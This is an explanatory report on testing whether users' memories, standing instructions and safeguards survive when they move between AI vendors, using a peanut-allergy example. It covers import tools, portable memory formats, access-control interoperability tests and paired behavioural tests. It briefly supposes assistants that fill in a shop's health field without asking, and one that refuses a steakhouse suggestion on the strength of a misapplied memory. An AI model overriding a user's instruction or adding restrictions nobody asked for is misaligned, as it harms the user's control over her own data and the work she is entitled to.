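# Testing whether user context and safeguards carry over between AI vendors

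## What is carried between AI systems, and four things a test can ask

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini consists of a model, which is the trained network that produces the text, and the product around it, with its own instructions, memory, filters and interface. Each vendor (the company that supplies the assistant, here OpenAI, Anthropic or Google) keeps its own store of what users have told the assistant and restricts its models in its own way. When a person changes vendor, user context and safeguards stay behind unless someone carries them over. User context is the facts, preferences and standing instructions that a user has given the system, or that it has inferred about them, and that it should take into account. A safeguard is a rule or technical measure meant to stop the system from causing harm.

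A woman with a severe peanut allergy might tell her assistant about the allergy and instruct it to ask her before giving health details to any shop, then switch to another vendor. The allergy is context and the instruction is a safeguard, although she typed both into the same box and the old assistant may store them as adjacent lines of text.

### What an assistant holds about a person

According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT draws on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files in the user's library and content from connected apps such as Gmail. The user writes custom instructions herself, while saved memories are separate entries that ChatGPT adds, either at her request or unasked. There is also a high-level memory summary, which can leave out details. The allergy might therefore be recorded in a chat from last spring, a saved memory, an allergist's letter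 among her files, or all three, and no single screen lists every copy. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, one user reports being less confident that standing constraints survive now that ChatGPT synthesises them. This is one person's impression, but a test could settle whether the worry is justified.

ChatGPT stores most memories without the user asking it to. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from people who had requested their ChatGPT data under European privacy law and donated it. Only 84 entries, about 4%, followed a message with an explicit request such as "remember" or "note that". This count comes from a keyword search, so it misses requests worded differently. The researchers judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said, and the rest to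 be more loosely tied to the conversation. Health information appeared in the memories of 35% of the 80 participants, even though OpenAI's policy is that ChatGPT should not store it unless asked. That share is approximate because a model labelled the health information, and it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on average.

This matters for a transfer because a fact and a guess look the same once both are written as text. The woman declared that she is "allergic to peanuts", but "anxious about eating out" might be the old assistant's inference. Stanford HAI's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026), the report of a workshop on portable memory, argues that any common standard must keep the two apart and record where each entry came from. Without that record, the new vendor's system has no basis for giving the allergy more weight than the anxiety.

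### Where safeguards sit

A safeguard can be implemented in several places. A vendor can train it into the model, or a vendor or business can write it into the system prompt, the standing text the model receives before the user's first message. A separate guard model can read inputs or outputs and flag or block those that break a policy. Product settings can turn a feature off for everyone in a workplace, and permission controls can stop the assistant from opening a file or sending a message until somebody approves.

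Behaviour specifications, which are vendors' published descriptions of how their models should behave, cover only part of this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that the Model Spec describes the model but not the rest of the product, where memory, monitoring and policy enforcement also affect behaviour. Users cannot see some of these layers working. For instance, turning off Memory in ChatGPT does not turn off what OpenAI describes as limited safety uses of context in rare, high-risk situations.

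Suppose the woman with the allergy had an assistant with a permission control that stopped it and showed her a button whenever it was about to fill in a shop's form. Her new assistant receives only the sentence "ask before giving health details to any shop", without the control. Whether she gets the same protection now depends on the model following that sentence every time, whereas the old software would not proceed without her permission.

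### Four questions

Tests of whether context or a safeguard has carried over can ask four different things, each harder to answer than the one before:

1. Arrival: does the item reach the new system intact?
2. Honouring: does the new system act as the item requires, because the item is there?
3. Likeness: do different systems act on it alike?
4. Outside proof: can someone who does not work for the vendor establish any of this?

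User context already fails to arrive in some transfers. Several vendors now offer import tools, and Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* warns that Claude's memory focuses on work and may not keep imported personal details unrelated to it, such as a peanut allergy. Her instruction to ask before sharing it may be more likely to survive, since Anthropic's prompt for extracting memories from the old assistant requests rules such as "always do X" and "never do Y". Losing the allergy is dangerous at dinner, but losing only the instruction arguably leaves her worse off than a transfer that failed completely, because the new assistant then holds a health detail with no limit on sharing it.

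Words can also arrive with their meaning changed. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026) points out that the vendors' memories share no schema (an agreed set of fields and definitions). It adds that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools, specifies how memories travel but not how to represent their meaning. "Severe peanut allergy" could therefore end up in a list of food preferences beside "dislikes coriander". Where a written format exists, a conformance test can check arrival because there is an exact right answer for the entry to match.

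Now suppose both lines arrive word for word and she can see them in the new assistant's memory panel. She asks for picnic recipes, and the second suggestion is chicken satay with peanut sauce. The item arrived, but the system did not follow it. According to OpenAI figures reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, ChatGPT scored 82.8% on factual recall in 2026 and 71.3% on adherence to preferences. The gap suggests that recall is easier than adherence, but it does not directly give the share of facts that ChatGPT remembers and then ignores, because the two scores may come from different test items.

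Checking for honouring takes a behavioural test. A tester writes probes, which are inputs designed to show whether the assistant keeps a rule, and a human or model judges whether each response kept it. An assistant that answers the picnic request with fruit salad and cheese sandwiches passes, even if it ignored the allergy and would have given anyone the same menu. To show that the context made the difference, the tester has to run the same request with and without the allergy in the context.

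Two assistants can both follow her instruction and still behave differently. Suppose an online grocer's checkout form has a box for dietary needs. One assistant asks her before filling it in. The other reasons that she chose the grocer and wants safe food, so it enters "peanut allergy" and asks only at pharmacies. The instruction also doesn't settle whether a restaurant that delivers is a shop. Both assistants might score well on plain cases and differ on ambiguous ones like these. They may also differ in how often they ask, with one asking 99 times in 100 and the other 93. Whether that counts as the same behaviour depends on the equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that will still pass as "alike". A tester who picks the margin after seeing the results can reach whichever verdict they like.

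Finally, two assistants may behave alike without any outsider being able to show it. If engineers at both vendors run thorough tests and find the assistants indistinguishable on the woman's instruction, she has only their word for it. An outside tester can send probes through an API, the programmatic way into a model, but that may bypass the memory, settings and filters of the app on her phone. The vendor may also change the system next month under the same name, which testers call drift. And the conversation may not show the act she cares about most, a health detail being sent to a shop's server. Stanford HAI says shared memory requires "enforceable, auditable operations rather than voluntary downstream compliance", a standard well beyond what a tester can check by reading the assistant's answers.

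### Who decides what compliance is

A behavioural test needs an answer key, and who should write it depends on whose safeguard is being tested. The two vendors that describe their arrangements most fully both recognise three parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the current Model Spec has OpenAI set boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both. In *Claude’s Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, Askell and Carlsmith name Anthropic, the operators who build on its platform, and users.

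The instruction to ask before telling a shop is the woman's, so she decides what counts as a shop. If she counts a delivery restaurant as one, an assistant that tells the restaurant without asking has broken her rule, however sensible its own reading. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within her own life and purview, and this looks like a clear case.

Other safeguards come from the organisation that deploys the model. A hospital might run a staff assistant on models from two vendors and forbid it to include a patient's diagnosis in orders to an outside caterer. A test of that safeguard is graded against the hospital's written policy, not a nurse's view of what would be reasonable. Askell and Carlsmith allow operators to make reasonable product decisions without explaining them.

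Each vendor sets the safeguards built into its own models. OpenAI distinguishes hard rules, which neither developers nor users can override, from defaults, which apply until someone asks for something else. Refusing to help make a bomb is a hard rule, while a neutral tone is a default, so a model that drops it on request is still following OpenAI's specification. A tester who mistakes a default for a hard rule will record false failures. The specification also applies only to OpenAI's models, so Claude doesn't break its own rules merely by departing from an OpenAI default.

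Ownership of a rule is harder to settle when more than one party gives instructions. If the woman shops through a grocer's own assistant, the grocer is the deploying organisation, and it may have told the assistant to collect dietary needs at checkout. OpenAI's ordering generally ranks a developer's instruction above a user's, so the assistant could follow the grocer's instruction instead of hers without malfunctioning. Her rule may also carry less weight after the transfer. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI's October 2026 revision treats memories as contextual evidence of what a person intends and prefers, so an order she once gave directly might reach the new system only as evidence of her wishes. Testers have to decide beforehand which of these outcomes count as failures.

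### Why people want an answer

People sometimes switch assistants for reasons other than better performance. *A turning point for AI portability* (2026), from DTI, a body that promotes data transfers between online services, describes users choosing assistants on values, sometimes in quick reaction to the news, while vendors and internet commenters walk them through moving their data. A portable record would also spare patients from repeating their allergies and medications to one institution after another, often while ill. There is also a competition argument for portability. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes a "context flywheel" in which each conversation improves the assistant's results, better results bring more use, and the accumulated context makes leaving harder.

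Organisations need to know whether user context and safeguards carry over even if their users never switch vendors. Moure and colleagues note that companies such as Perplexity and the code editor Cursor use models from several providers, and that the OpenRouter platform lets developers switch models dynamically based on price or features. A business may therefore check its safety rule against one model and be serving a different one later the same day.

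Article 20 of the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, already gives people the right to download their data and to have it sent directly from one company to another. DTI reports that, with few exceptions, direct transfer of AI data remains unfinished. Campaigners have asked the European Commission to bring chatbots under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Regulators would find it hard to enforce a duty to transfer data without an agreed way to tell whether a transfer had worked.

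### The case against uniform treatment

Vendors may have good reasons to differ. OpenAI argues that defining "helpful and safe" behaviour involves value judgements that greater intelligence does not settle. Anthropic goes further in preferring judgement to fixed rules. Askell and Carlsmith accept that this comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability", and reserve firm rules mainly for cases where errors would be severe. A model that relies on judgement may treat two similar requests differently and be right both times, but a test of uniformity would penalise the difference. If people choose vendors partly for their values, making every assistant behave alike would also remove that basis for choosing.

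This objection applies most strongly to making vendors' own safeguards uniform. It applies much less to the woman's instruction, because she set it, it concerns her own data, and she has an interest in it meaning the same thing whichever vendor she uses.

Moving context also creates a privacy problem, because another company then holds every item that moves. *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) notes that a portable profile is "also a portable dossier", and that the exported file could be a liability at a checkpoint for someone living in a conflict zone. The imported data also falls under the new vendor's terms. Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* says that Google uses imported chats to improve its services, including by training its models. A woman who wanted to control which shops learned of her allergy may not have meant to let Google train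 models on that information.

The proposed remedies mostly involve moving less data. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, has released an open-source tool that flags sensitive conversations in an exported file and lets the user drop or redact them before the move. *Robust AI Personalization Controls* (Shah, South and colleagues, 2025) proposes a layer of preferences that the user governs, with limited access for each assistant that she can revoke. DTI's *The path forward for AI personal data portability* would make portable the personal data that a service uses to customise its behaviour, but not model weights or training data, and would have companies vet each other's security before any direct transfer. A test should therefore judge whether context arrived intact by comparing it with the items the user chose to bring. If she deliberately left the allergist's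 letter behind, a new assistant that has it fails the test.

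## Checking that context and permissions arrive intact

Someone who changes assistants today can bring her context along in two ways, and each loses different information. She can ask the old assistant to list what it has stored about her and paste that text into the new one, which is how Claude's memory import works. Or she can download an archive of her conversations and upload the file, as Gemini allows.

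### Pasting a summary

To move to Claude, a user copies a prompt from Anthropic, gives it to her old assistant, and pastes the reply into a box in Claude's settings. The reply is meant to list every stored memory and anything learned from past conversations as dated entries, in her own words where possible, with nothing grouped or omitted. Claude then extracts what it treats as key information and saves it as separate entries, which she can read in the memory panel.

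Two models therefore edit the record during the transfer, and either can drop an entry. The old assistant writes its reply from whatever it can access at that moment, rather than copying out a database. Mem, whose Mem Agent has a similar import, warns that this covers only the history and memory available in that account or conversation. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT looks for past context only when it seems likely to improve a response, and what it has derived from old chats changes over time, so the same prompt may produce different lists at different times. Anthropic's prompt ends by having the old assistant confirm that the list is complete, but this is a weak check because a model that overlooked a memory while listing can overlook it again while confirming.

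The wording can change too. When the blogger DeepakNess (2026) ran Anthropic's prompt in Gemini, one entry read "You use n8n for automation (asked for help with expressions)". He had asked for help with n8n, an automation tool, and Gemini recorded this as a habit, with the request in brackets as evidence. If Claude drops the bracketed text when it extracts the entry, only the habit remains. A question about peanut-free satay could likewise arrive as "avoids peanuts", which is much weaker than stating an allergy.

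Some of the loss at Claude's end is deliberate. Claude focuses on work, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* also lists sensitive subjects, including health, that Claude does not store by default. The user can opt in, but only for the future, so an allergy she mentioned last month stays out until she mentions it again. If her phone has an old version of the app, Claude won't save the allergy even after she opts in and repeats it. Claude never saves a few things, such as immigration status and financial account numbers, even on request. Anthropic doesn't say whether pasted imports are filtered the same way. A tester can find out by importing the allergy once with the setting off and once with it on, and should note the app version both times. The instruction to ask before giving health details to a shop needs the same test, since it also mentions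 health.

Anthropic labels the import experimental and warns that Claude may not always take in what the user pastes. But it advertises the import more confidently, promising in *Switch to Claude without starting over* that Claude "picks up right where you left off". Shanklin (2026) goes further in the headline *Here's How To Switch From ChatGPT To Claude Without Losing Any Information*.

Anthropic also allowed for losses within its own product. KIberblick's *Claudes Gedächtnis* (2026) reports that Anthropic redesigned Claude's memory on 25 August 2026 and, until 9 September, let users export their old memory and paste back anything Claude seemed to have forgotten. If a vendor can't rule out gaps between two versions of its own memory, testers have little reason to assume that memory will transfer intact between competitors.

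### Uploading an archive

Google's *Make the switch* announced two ways to import context into Gemini: pasting in a summary, much as Claude allows, and uploading full chat histories. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) promoted both again on 19 November. To upload a history, the user requests an export from ChatGPT or Claude, waits for the download, and gives Gemini the ZIP file. Google accepts up to five files a day, each up to 5 GB, and the import can take a day.

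An archive keeps the original messages, so the sentence in which the woman mentioned her allergy arrives as she typed it, with the exchange around it, without a model having to select it for saving. Anything stored outside the messages tends to go missing. Google describes the upload as importing chats and doesn't promise to import custom instructions or saved memories, which ChatGPT stores separately from chats. Claude's export does contain memory entries, but Google doesn't mention reading those either.

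Limits that a user set by pressing a button are especially likely to be lost in a transfer. ChatGPT has an option, "Don't mention this again", that reduces references to a piece of information without deleting the chat it came from. Suppose the woman used it on a broken engagement. The chats about the engagement are still in her archive, but her click is not a message in any of them, so Gemini would probably receive the story without any sign that she didn't want it mentioned.

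Archives also contain statements that are no longer true. If "I'm vegetarian" from 2024 and "I eat fish now" from 2026 both transfer, the new system has to determine which is current. A summary might have kept only the current one.

Some context is lost simply because chats are not exported or imported. An interrupted upload can leave chats partly imported, and Google advises deleting the import and starting again if this happens. Claude's export lets users choose a date range, and a range that begins in June silently leaves out an allergy mentioned in April. Before reading any content, a tester should compare the number of conversations in the export file with the number that appear in Gemini.

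### What the vendors offer now

Secondary accounts of these features conflict, so the table below follows the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

| Assistant | Import from another vendor | What a tester should allow for |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None on the memory help page | The memory summary can omit details; saved memories and custom instructions sit elsewhere |
| Claude | Pasted text | Mostly keeps work topics; stores health only after the user opts in |
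| Gemini | Pasted text, or a ZIP file of chats | Personal accounts of adults only; the help page excludes the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, which may have changed since |
| Meta AI | None on the help pages | An export can take 30 days to arrive and stays available for four |

The sources conflict most clearly on Meta. Tech and Social Cohesion reported in October 2026 that Meta lets people import chat files from other services, but the import Meta describes moves a person's history from the old Meta.ai website to the new one. The report may be right, because help pages lag behind products, but a tester should check that the app has the feature before planning around it. Meta's exports involve a wait, though Meta can also send them to an outside service and repeat them on a schedule.

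### Proposals for a common format

Without a common format, every pair of assistants needs its own conversion in each direction, so four assistants need 12 conversions and ten need 90. If all of them used one format, each would need only one exporter and one importer, for a total of 8 with four assistants and 20 with ten. The Data Transfer Initiative's *Open infrastructure* illustrates the work of pairwise conversion with photo albums, where each pair of companies has to spend months on files of unusual size or format.

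The initiative (DTI) has published an AI Conversation Schema for exported chat histories. It defines a structure for messages, context and metadata, so that an importer can read histories from any vendor in the same way. DTI and the AI company Inflection have also released a data model for such histories. The schema would make importing easier for Gemini, but because it is built around conversations, a standing limit would probably still arrive as one message among thousands.

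Shah and colleagues proposed the Human Context Protocol, a user-governed layer of preferences. A user's preferences would stay in a store she chooses, and each assistant would connect to it through a server, so she could switch assistants without copying anything. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives that server three tools. Schema definition specifies the kinds of preferences and their form, preference search retrieves those relevant to a task, and preference update writes changes back. The server works the same way with any assistant and any storage software.

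This would prevent losses in transit, but a search can miss things too. At a grocer's checkout, the new assistant might search for "dietary needs" and retrieve the allergy but not the rule about telling shops, which could be filed under privacy. A tester would have to try many searches and count how often the rule is retrieved with the allergy. Shah and colleagues built a working prototype, while the Lab still describes a reference implementation as a goal.

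*Memory Belongs to the User* (Kryvoblotskyi, Stulova and Hamolia, 2026), from the software company MacPaw, contains the most detailed proposal, a format called Portable Memory. An export is a folder of plain text files that holds the records, a list of contents, a checksum for each file and a log of changes and deletions. There are 15 default types of record, including dated episodes, facts, and short profile blocks that an assistant should see in every prompt. The woman's allergy and her instruction both belong in a profile block, where the new assistant would not have to search for them.

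A program that reads the format must also keep any field it doesn't recognise and pass it on unchanged. If one vendor marks "anxious about eating out" as inferred, the mark remains after the data passes through a product that has no such category.

The format transfers each deletion as a separate record called a tombstone. A tombstone names the deleted item and lists any derived data the program also removed, such as extracted facts and cached search data. An importer applies the tombstones before it adds anything, so an old backup can't restore a deleted item.

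Others are working on the same problem. Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues mention a separate format called Portable Agent Memory, a draft submitted to the internet standards body IETF, and a proposed community group at the web standards body W3C. Having several competing standards would bring back some of the conversion problem that a single standard is meant to solve.

### What a reference file can prove

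A written format makes an exact test possible. Two programs can hold the same data and still write it differently, for example with the fields in another order or with `1.0` in place of `1`. Portable Memory therefore allows only one way of writing each record, with sorted fields, no spare spaces and the shortest form of every number. A program given `{"a":1.0}` must write `{"a":1}`. MacPaw supplies a file of 26 test cases, each with an input, the exact bytes expected as output, and a SHA-256 hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte does. A developer runs her own program on the inputs and checks that its output matches the expected bytes exactly, so the test needs no judge or score.

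The test kit also contains a complete sample export. A program imports it and exports it again, and the two copies must be identical. The sample includes a field and a whole record type that the format doesn't define, so a program that discards what it can't interpret fails. For deletions, the tests import an outdated export that still contains erased items and check that those items stay erased.

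MacPaw grades implementations on four levels. L0 requires a valid export, and L1 requires a lossless import. L2 requires that deleting an item also deletes everything derived from it, and L3 adds audit records and signed deletions. Only implementations at L2 or above earn the conformance badge.

MacPaw's two implementations, one in Python and one in Swift, pass all 26 cases and can exchange exports without altering a byte. This proves that the two programs agree on these files, but because they have the same author, both could contain the same misreading of the specification. That is one reason Kryvoblotskyi and colleagues call an independent implementation the most valuable contribution anyone could make. They also limit the guarantee to the inputs they have tested, which exclude integers beyond 64 bits and some unusual characters in field names. As of July 2026, the only product using the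 format was MacPaw's own memory system.

An exact copy can also preserve errors in the original. Dash and colleagues found that some ChatGPT memories were only loosely linked to what the user had said, and a lossless format would transfer those memories unchanged. A matching file also doesn't show that the live assistant uses the record when it answers, so checking this requires a behavioural test.

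### Access controls across vendors' products

Some limits are set in the software that controls what the assistant can access, rather than in the assistant's memory. The hospital in the earlier example might let its staff assistant place orders with an outside caterer but block it from patient records. If the hospital changes vendors, that control should still work without anyone rebuilding it. In 2026 the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, organised a test of whether controls like this work across products that use MCP, the protocol for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools.

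Under MCP, the client is the part of an AI agent that makes requests, and the server is the program that gives access to a tool or data source. Before the client can use the server, it needs an access token, a digital pass that it gets from a separate authorisation server under the OAuth standard.

One of the two scenarios the Foundation chose is agent governance, which means that only authorised agents can reach an organisation's resources. The client identifies itself with the web address of a description it has published. The authorisation server reads the description, can check the client against a list of approved clients, and issues the pass. If the client has no pass, the MCP server must refuse the request and direct it to where it can get one.

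The other scenario crosses from one organisation to another, as when the hospital's assistant needs the caterer's ordering system. The hospital's identity service issues a signed statement about who the nurse is, and the client exchanges it at the caterer's authorisation server for a pass that works there, so she doesn't have to log in again. This keeps the hospital in charge of which staff and agents have access. Agentic AI Foundation's *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* says that when employees instead approve each tool one by one, administrators lose track of which agents can reach what, and employees get so many requests that they approve them blindly.

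The participants test one another's products. Under the OpenID Foundation's test plan, *Gartner IAM Summit Dec 2026 MCP Security Interoperability Event*, each participant fills in a table about its partner, ticking the features that worked, leaving failures blank and writing "unable to test" where its own product lacks the feature. The organisers accept the tables only if no participant has ticked a feature that another participant in the same test left blank or marked "unable to test".

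The rules for passing are lenient. A product needs only one tick in the summary table to count as a successful participant, and passing with any one partner earns a tick in the published results, even if the product fails with the others. In one of the plan's worked samples, an authorisation server fails a login method with one client, but its final table still shows a tick for that method because it worked with other clients. The OpenID Foundation intends to publish the individual tables after the event, and a hospital choosing products should check them for the exact pair it means to buy.

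The hospital should also check what a tick covers. To earn one for cross-organisation access, a product needs a valid identity statement but does not need to support "scope", the part of a pass that sets what its holder may do. At the hospital, scope could determine whether a client can only order lunch or can also open a record. A product can also earn a tick for client identity without the feature that restricts access to approved clients. The organisers left AuthZEN, a standard that can authorise individual tool calls, for a possible later event. If the hospital wants to know whether products refuse improper requests, it should therefore add its own tests. It could try connecting an unapproved client, using an expired pass, and using an ordering pass to read records, all of which should be refused.

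The Foundation scheduled the results for a conference in Las Vegas on 7 to 9 December 2026, and had published none by 5 December.

### Counting what arrived

Claude's and Gemini's imports come with no reference file, so a tester has to make an answer key by planting known items. She opens a new account with the old assistant and gives it 50 items, say 30 preferences, 10 facts and 10 limits, all unusual enough that a model wouldn't produce them by chance. She should put a few in the custom instructions, introduce a few with the word "remember", and mention most in passing, because ChatGPT creates most of its memories without being asked.

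Before moving anything, she checks what the old assistant has stored. She should count any item it never recorded separately, because the transfer can't have lost it. Suppose all 50 are there. She runs the import, opens the new assistant's memory panel and marks each planted item as kept, altered or lost. An altered item is still recognisable but means something else, as when "ask before giving health details to any shop" turns into "values privacy when shopping". Any entry that matches nothing she planted counts as invented. If the new assistant has merged two items into one entry, she still counts two.

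Say she finds 41 kept, 4 altered, 5 lost and 3 invented. Recall is the share of planted items that arrived intact:

recall = kept ÷ planted = 41 ÷ 50 = 82%

Precision is the share of what the new assistant now holds that is correct:

precision = kept ÷ (kept + altered + invented) = 41 ÷ 48 ≈ 85%

If she had counted the altered items as kept, the figures would be 90% and 94%. She needs to decide how to count them before she sees the results. She should not count a limit whose meaning has changed as kept, because it may permit what the user wanted to prevent.

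For an uploaded archive, she first counts how many of the planted sentences appear in the imported chats, which should be nearly all of them. Then she asks the new assistant to list the information it has about her and scores the list as above. If an item is in the chats but not on the list, the vendor has received it, but it may not have reached the part of the system that shapes answers.

Recall weights every item equally, so the worse of two transfers can score higher. Suppose one transfer loses ten preferences, for a recall of 80%, while another loses a single limit and scores 98%. After the first, the woman gets recipes in ounces and long-winded emails, notices within days, and corrects the assistant. After the second, everything looks normal because the allergy is in the memory panel and the recipes are safe, but the assistant fills in the dietary box for each new shop without asking.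 She may not find out for months, and she can't take the information back from the shops.

A tester could give limits more weight. If each limit counts as 20 points and everything else as 1, the full set is worth 240. The transfer that lost ten preferences then scores 230, or 96%, and the one that lost a limit scores 220, or 92%. Any weight above 10 reverses the order of the two transfers. But 20 is arbitrary, and a tester could pick a weight to suit the vendor she prefers. It is simpler to report limits separately and fail any transfer that loses one.

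Requiring every limit to arrive is a demanding rule. If a user has ten limits and each has a 98% chance of arriving, independently of the others, the chance that all ten arrive is about 82% (0.98^10), so nearly one transfer in five would fail. A user with only a few limits can check them by hand after the import and type in any that are missing.

### Leaving things behind

Users often don't want everything to arrive, although the calculation so far assumes they do. The Center for Democracy and Technology built its redaction tool, Selective Memory, for these users. According to Tech and Social Cohesion, the tool runs on the user's computer and finds sensitive conversations in a ChatGPT or Claude export by matching keywords and patterns for subjects such as health, finances and location.

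A keyword rule that looks for "allergy" would miss "my throat closes up when I eat satay". The categories also reflect particular risks, and Tech and Social Cohesion points out that in Goma or Aleppo the dangerous detail may be a person's religion or attendance at a protest. For now, the user has to install Python and review conversations one at a time, which is a lot of work for someone with years of them. The Center presents the tool as a demonstration meant to prompt the AI companies to act.

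The tester marks some of the planted items to stay behind and removes them before the transfer. Suppose she marks 8 of the 50. Of the other 42, 37 arrive intact, 2 arrive altered and 3 don't arrive. One of the 8 arrives anyway, and the new assistant invents 3 entries. Recall is 37 out of 42, or 88%. Precision is 37 out of the 43 entries in the new assistant, or 86%, because altered, invented and unwanted entries all count as errors. The tester should report the leak rate, 1 in 8, alongside both figures. If recall were measured against all 50 items, a transfer that ignored her choices and moved everything would score 100%.

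An unwanted item can leak because the old assistant has more than one copy of it. If a user deletes her chats about a job search and then asks the old assistant for a summary, the summary may still mention the search, because deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude can leave behind the memories created from it. Anthropic suggests customising the export prompt to exclude sensitive information, but this relies on the old assistant to recognise and omit it. It is safer to read the summary and cut unwanted lines before pasting it into the new assistant.

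Redaction can also remove too much. The sentence "ask before giving health details to any shop" contains the word "health", so a keyword rule may flag the conversation containing it. If the woman drops that conversation, she loses the limit, but her allergy may still reach the new assistant through an old request for a peanut-free recipe. A test of any redaction tool should therefore include limits that mention the subjects it flags.

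## Testing whether an assistant acts on what it knows about the user

An assistant can have a user's peanut allergy in memory and still suggest chicken satay for her picnic. To find out whether the allergy affects its answers, a tester has to compare them with the answers it would give to the same requests from someone without the allergy.

### The paired test

A paired test repeats one request while changing only what the assistant knows about the user. For the allergy, the tester needs three conditions: the assistant knows about the allergy, knows nothing about the user, and knows something that should make no difference, such as that she wears glasses. The test measures how the assistant's responses differ between these conditions.

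Suppose the tester writes 100 requests that should each draw a warning if the user is allergic to peanuts. She runs them on two systems and counts the warnings from each.

| System | Knows about the allergy | Knows nothing | Knows she wears glasses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 30 | 31 |
| B | 92 | 88 | 88 |

Systems A and B both pass 92% of the time, but only A shows much sign of using the context. A gives 62 more warnings when it knows about the user's allergy, while B gives only 4 more because it already warns almost everyone about peanuts.

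B protects the woman just as well on these 100 requests, and it could have added only 12 more warnings. On other requests, it may put her at risk by warning about satay, a famous peanut dish, but not about a Mexican mole sauce, which often contains peanuts too. The tester can get a clearer result by choosing requests that rarely draw a peanut warning when the assistant knows nothing about the user.

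The test needs an irrelevant detail, such as the user's glasses, as a control because any extra text in memory can change an answer. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five inexpensive models on 100 everyday decisions and counted answers that left out something critical. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did this 16% of the time when its memory held only the facts behind the question, and 28% of the time when three irrelevant lines were added. When the added lines instead described the user as anxious and bad with numbers, the rate was 38%. Comparing only the first and last rates would attribute the whole 22-point increase to the description, although adding irrelevant text had raised the rate by 12 points.

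A tester can also catch a system like B by presenting the same situation twice, each time with a different fact about the user that calls for a different answer. In *PReMind* (2026), which combines personal memory with pictures of hazards, two cases might show the same collapsed person, with low blood pressure on record in one and a defibrillator at home in the other. The model has to get both right, so a stock answer that suits only one case fails. The model introduced in *PReMind* passed 12.8% of these pairs, more than its base model did. For the picnic, the second user might have no allergies and a jar of peanut butter to finish, so an assistant that avoids peanuts for everybody would get her case wrong.

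The same design works for the instruction to ask before giving health details to any shop. The tester has the assistant fill in a grocer's checkout form with the instruction in memory, without it, and with an unrelated instruction such as "use metric units". If the assistant asks before filling in the dietary box in all three cases, the instruction may have had no effect. The tester should also note whether, with the instruction in memory, the assistant asks before entering the delivery address, which the woman never wanted it to do.

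### What the judge should know

Whether an answer is judged safe can depend on what information the judge has about the user. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) put general health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A judge model scored each answer for safety from 1 to 7, once for a generic user and once for a specific person described in a profile. Health care and finance professionals wrote the profiles, some of people with few difficulties and others of people with several at once, such as debt, isolation and chronic illness. When the judge had the profile, scores for the most vulnerable group fell from 5 ("safe") to 3 ("somewhat unsafe"), while scores for the least vulnerable stayed at 5 or rose towards 6.

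The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the user to each question. Scores for the most vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, so the assistants used some of the context, but a gap of about one point remained. Choosing better facts would probably not have closed that gap. On health questions, the five facts users said they would be most likely to mention included, on average, 4.5 of the five that professionals considered most relevant. Kempermann and colleagues did not check the judge against human experts, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

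A judge who knows about the allergy can introduce a different bias by favouring answers from an assistant that also knew about it. Evaluators can prevent this by telling the judge about the allergy every time but hiding what the assistant knew. Cahyono showed two judge models the user's facts, the question, the answer and a list of critical points, but not the assistant's memory. A point counted as missing only if both models judged it absent.

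*ConMem* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adds a check for improvements that happen by chance. A model words its answer differently each time, so an answer given with a memory may be better for unrelated reasons. A judge sees the answers with and without the memory in random order and picks the better one. An improvement counts only if a separate model then decides that the memory caused it.

They also vary the request, writing three for each memory: one where the memory should help, one where it should be irrelevant, and one where circumstances have changed so that relying on it would be a mistake. In their example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the assistant stores "user is strictly vegetarian". Three weeks later, it refuses to suggest a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. For the peanut allergy, the three requests could be for a picnic for the woman,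 help with a bicycle, and a gift hamper for a brother who eats anything.

Zhang and colleagues use these comparisons to decide which memories an assistant should keep. Their decisions matched those of real users for 75% of 1,079 memories. But users wanted to keep 72% of the memories, so keeping every memory would have matched their choices almost as often. The comparison can show how a memory changes an answer, but it is much weaker evidence of whether the user wants the assistant to have that memory.

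### Facts that never reach the model

Many memory systems store facts outside the model and, when a request arrives, search for stored text that resembles it. This works badly when the connection between a fact and the request depends on outside knowledge. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user with a tree-nut allergy who asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither the stored allergy nor the request mentions almonds.

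They built 125 tasks of this kind and inserted each fact into a long history, with 38 more conversations after it. Then they asked for the fact directly and, separately, made a request that depended on it. They tested six research and open-source memory systems and a simple search over the raw history, using GPT-5-mini to write the answers.

| Where the decisive fact was | Correct when asked for the fact | Correct when the request depended on it |
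|---|---|---|
| In the prompt beside the request | Not tested | 84.0% |
| In a store, best search result | 97.6% | 16.0% |
| In a short profile the model always saw | 98.4% | 68.8% |

The model's knowledge usually included the fact that macarons contain almonds, and the store usually held the user's allergy, but the search failed to retrieve the allergy when it was relevant. Across set-ups, the decisive fact reached the model in 0.8% to 12% of the requests that depended on it.

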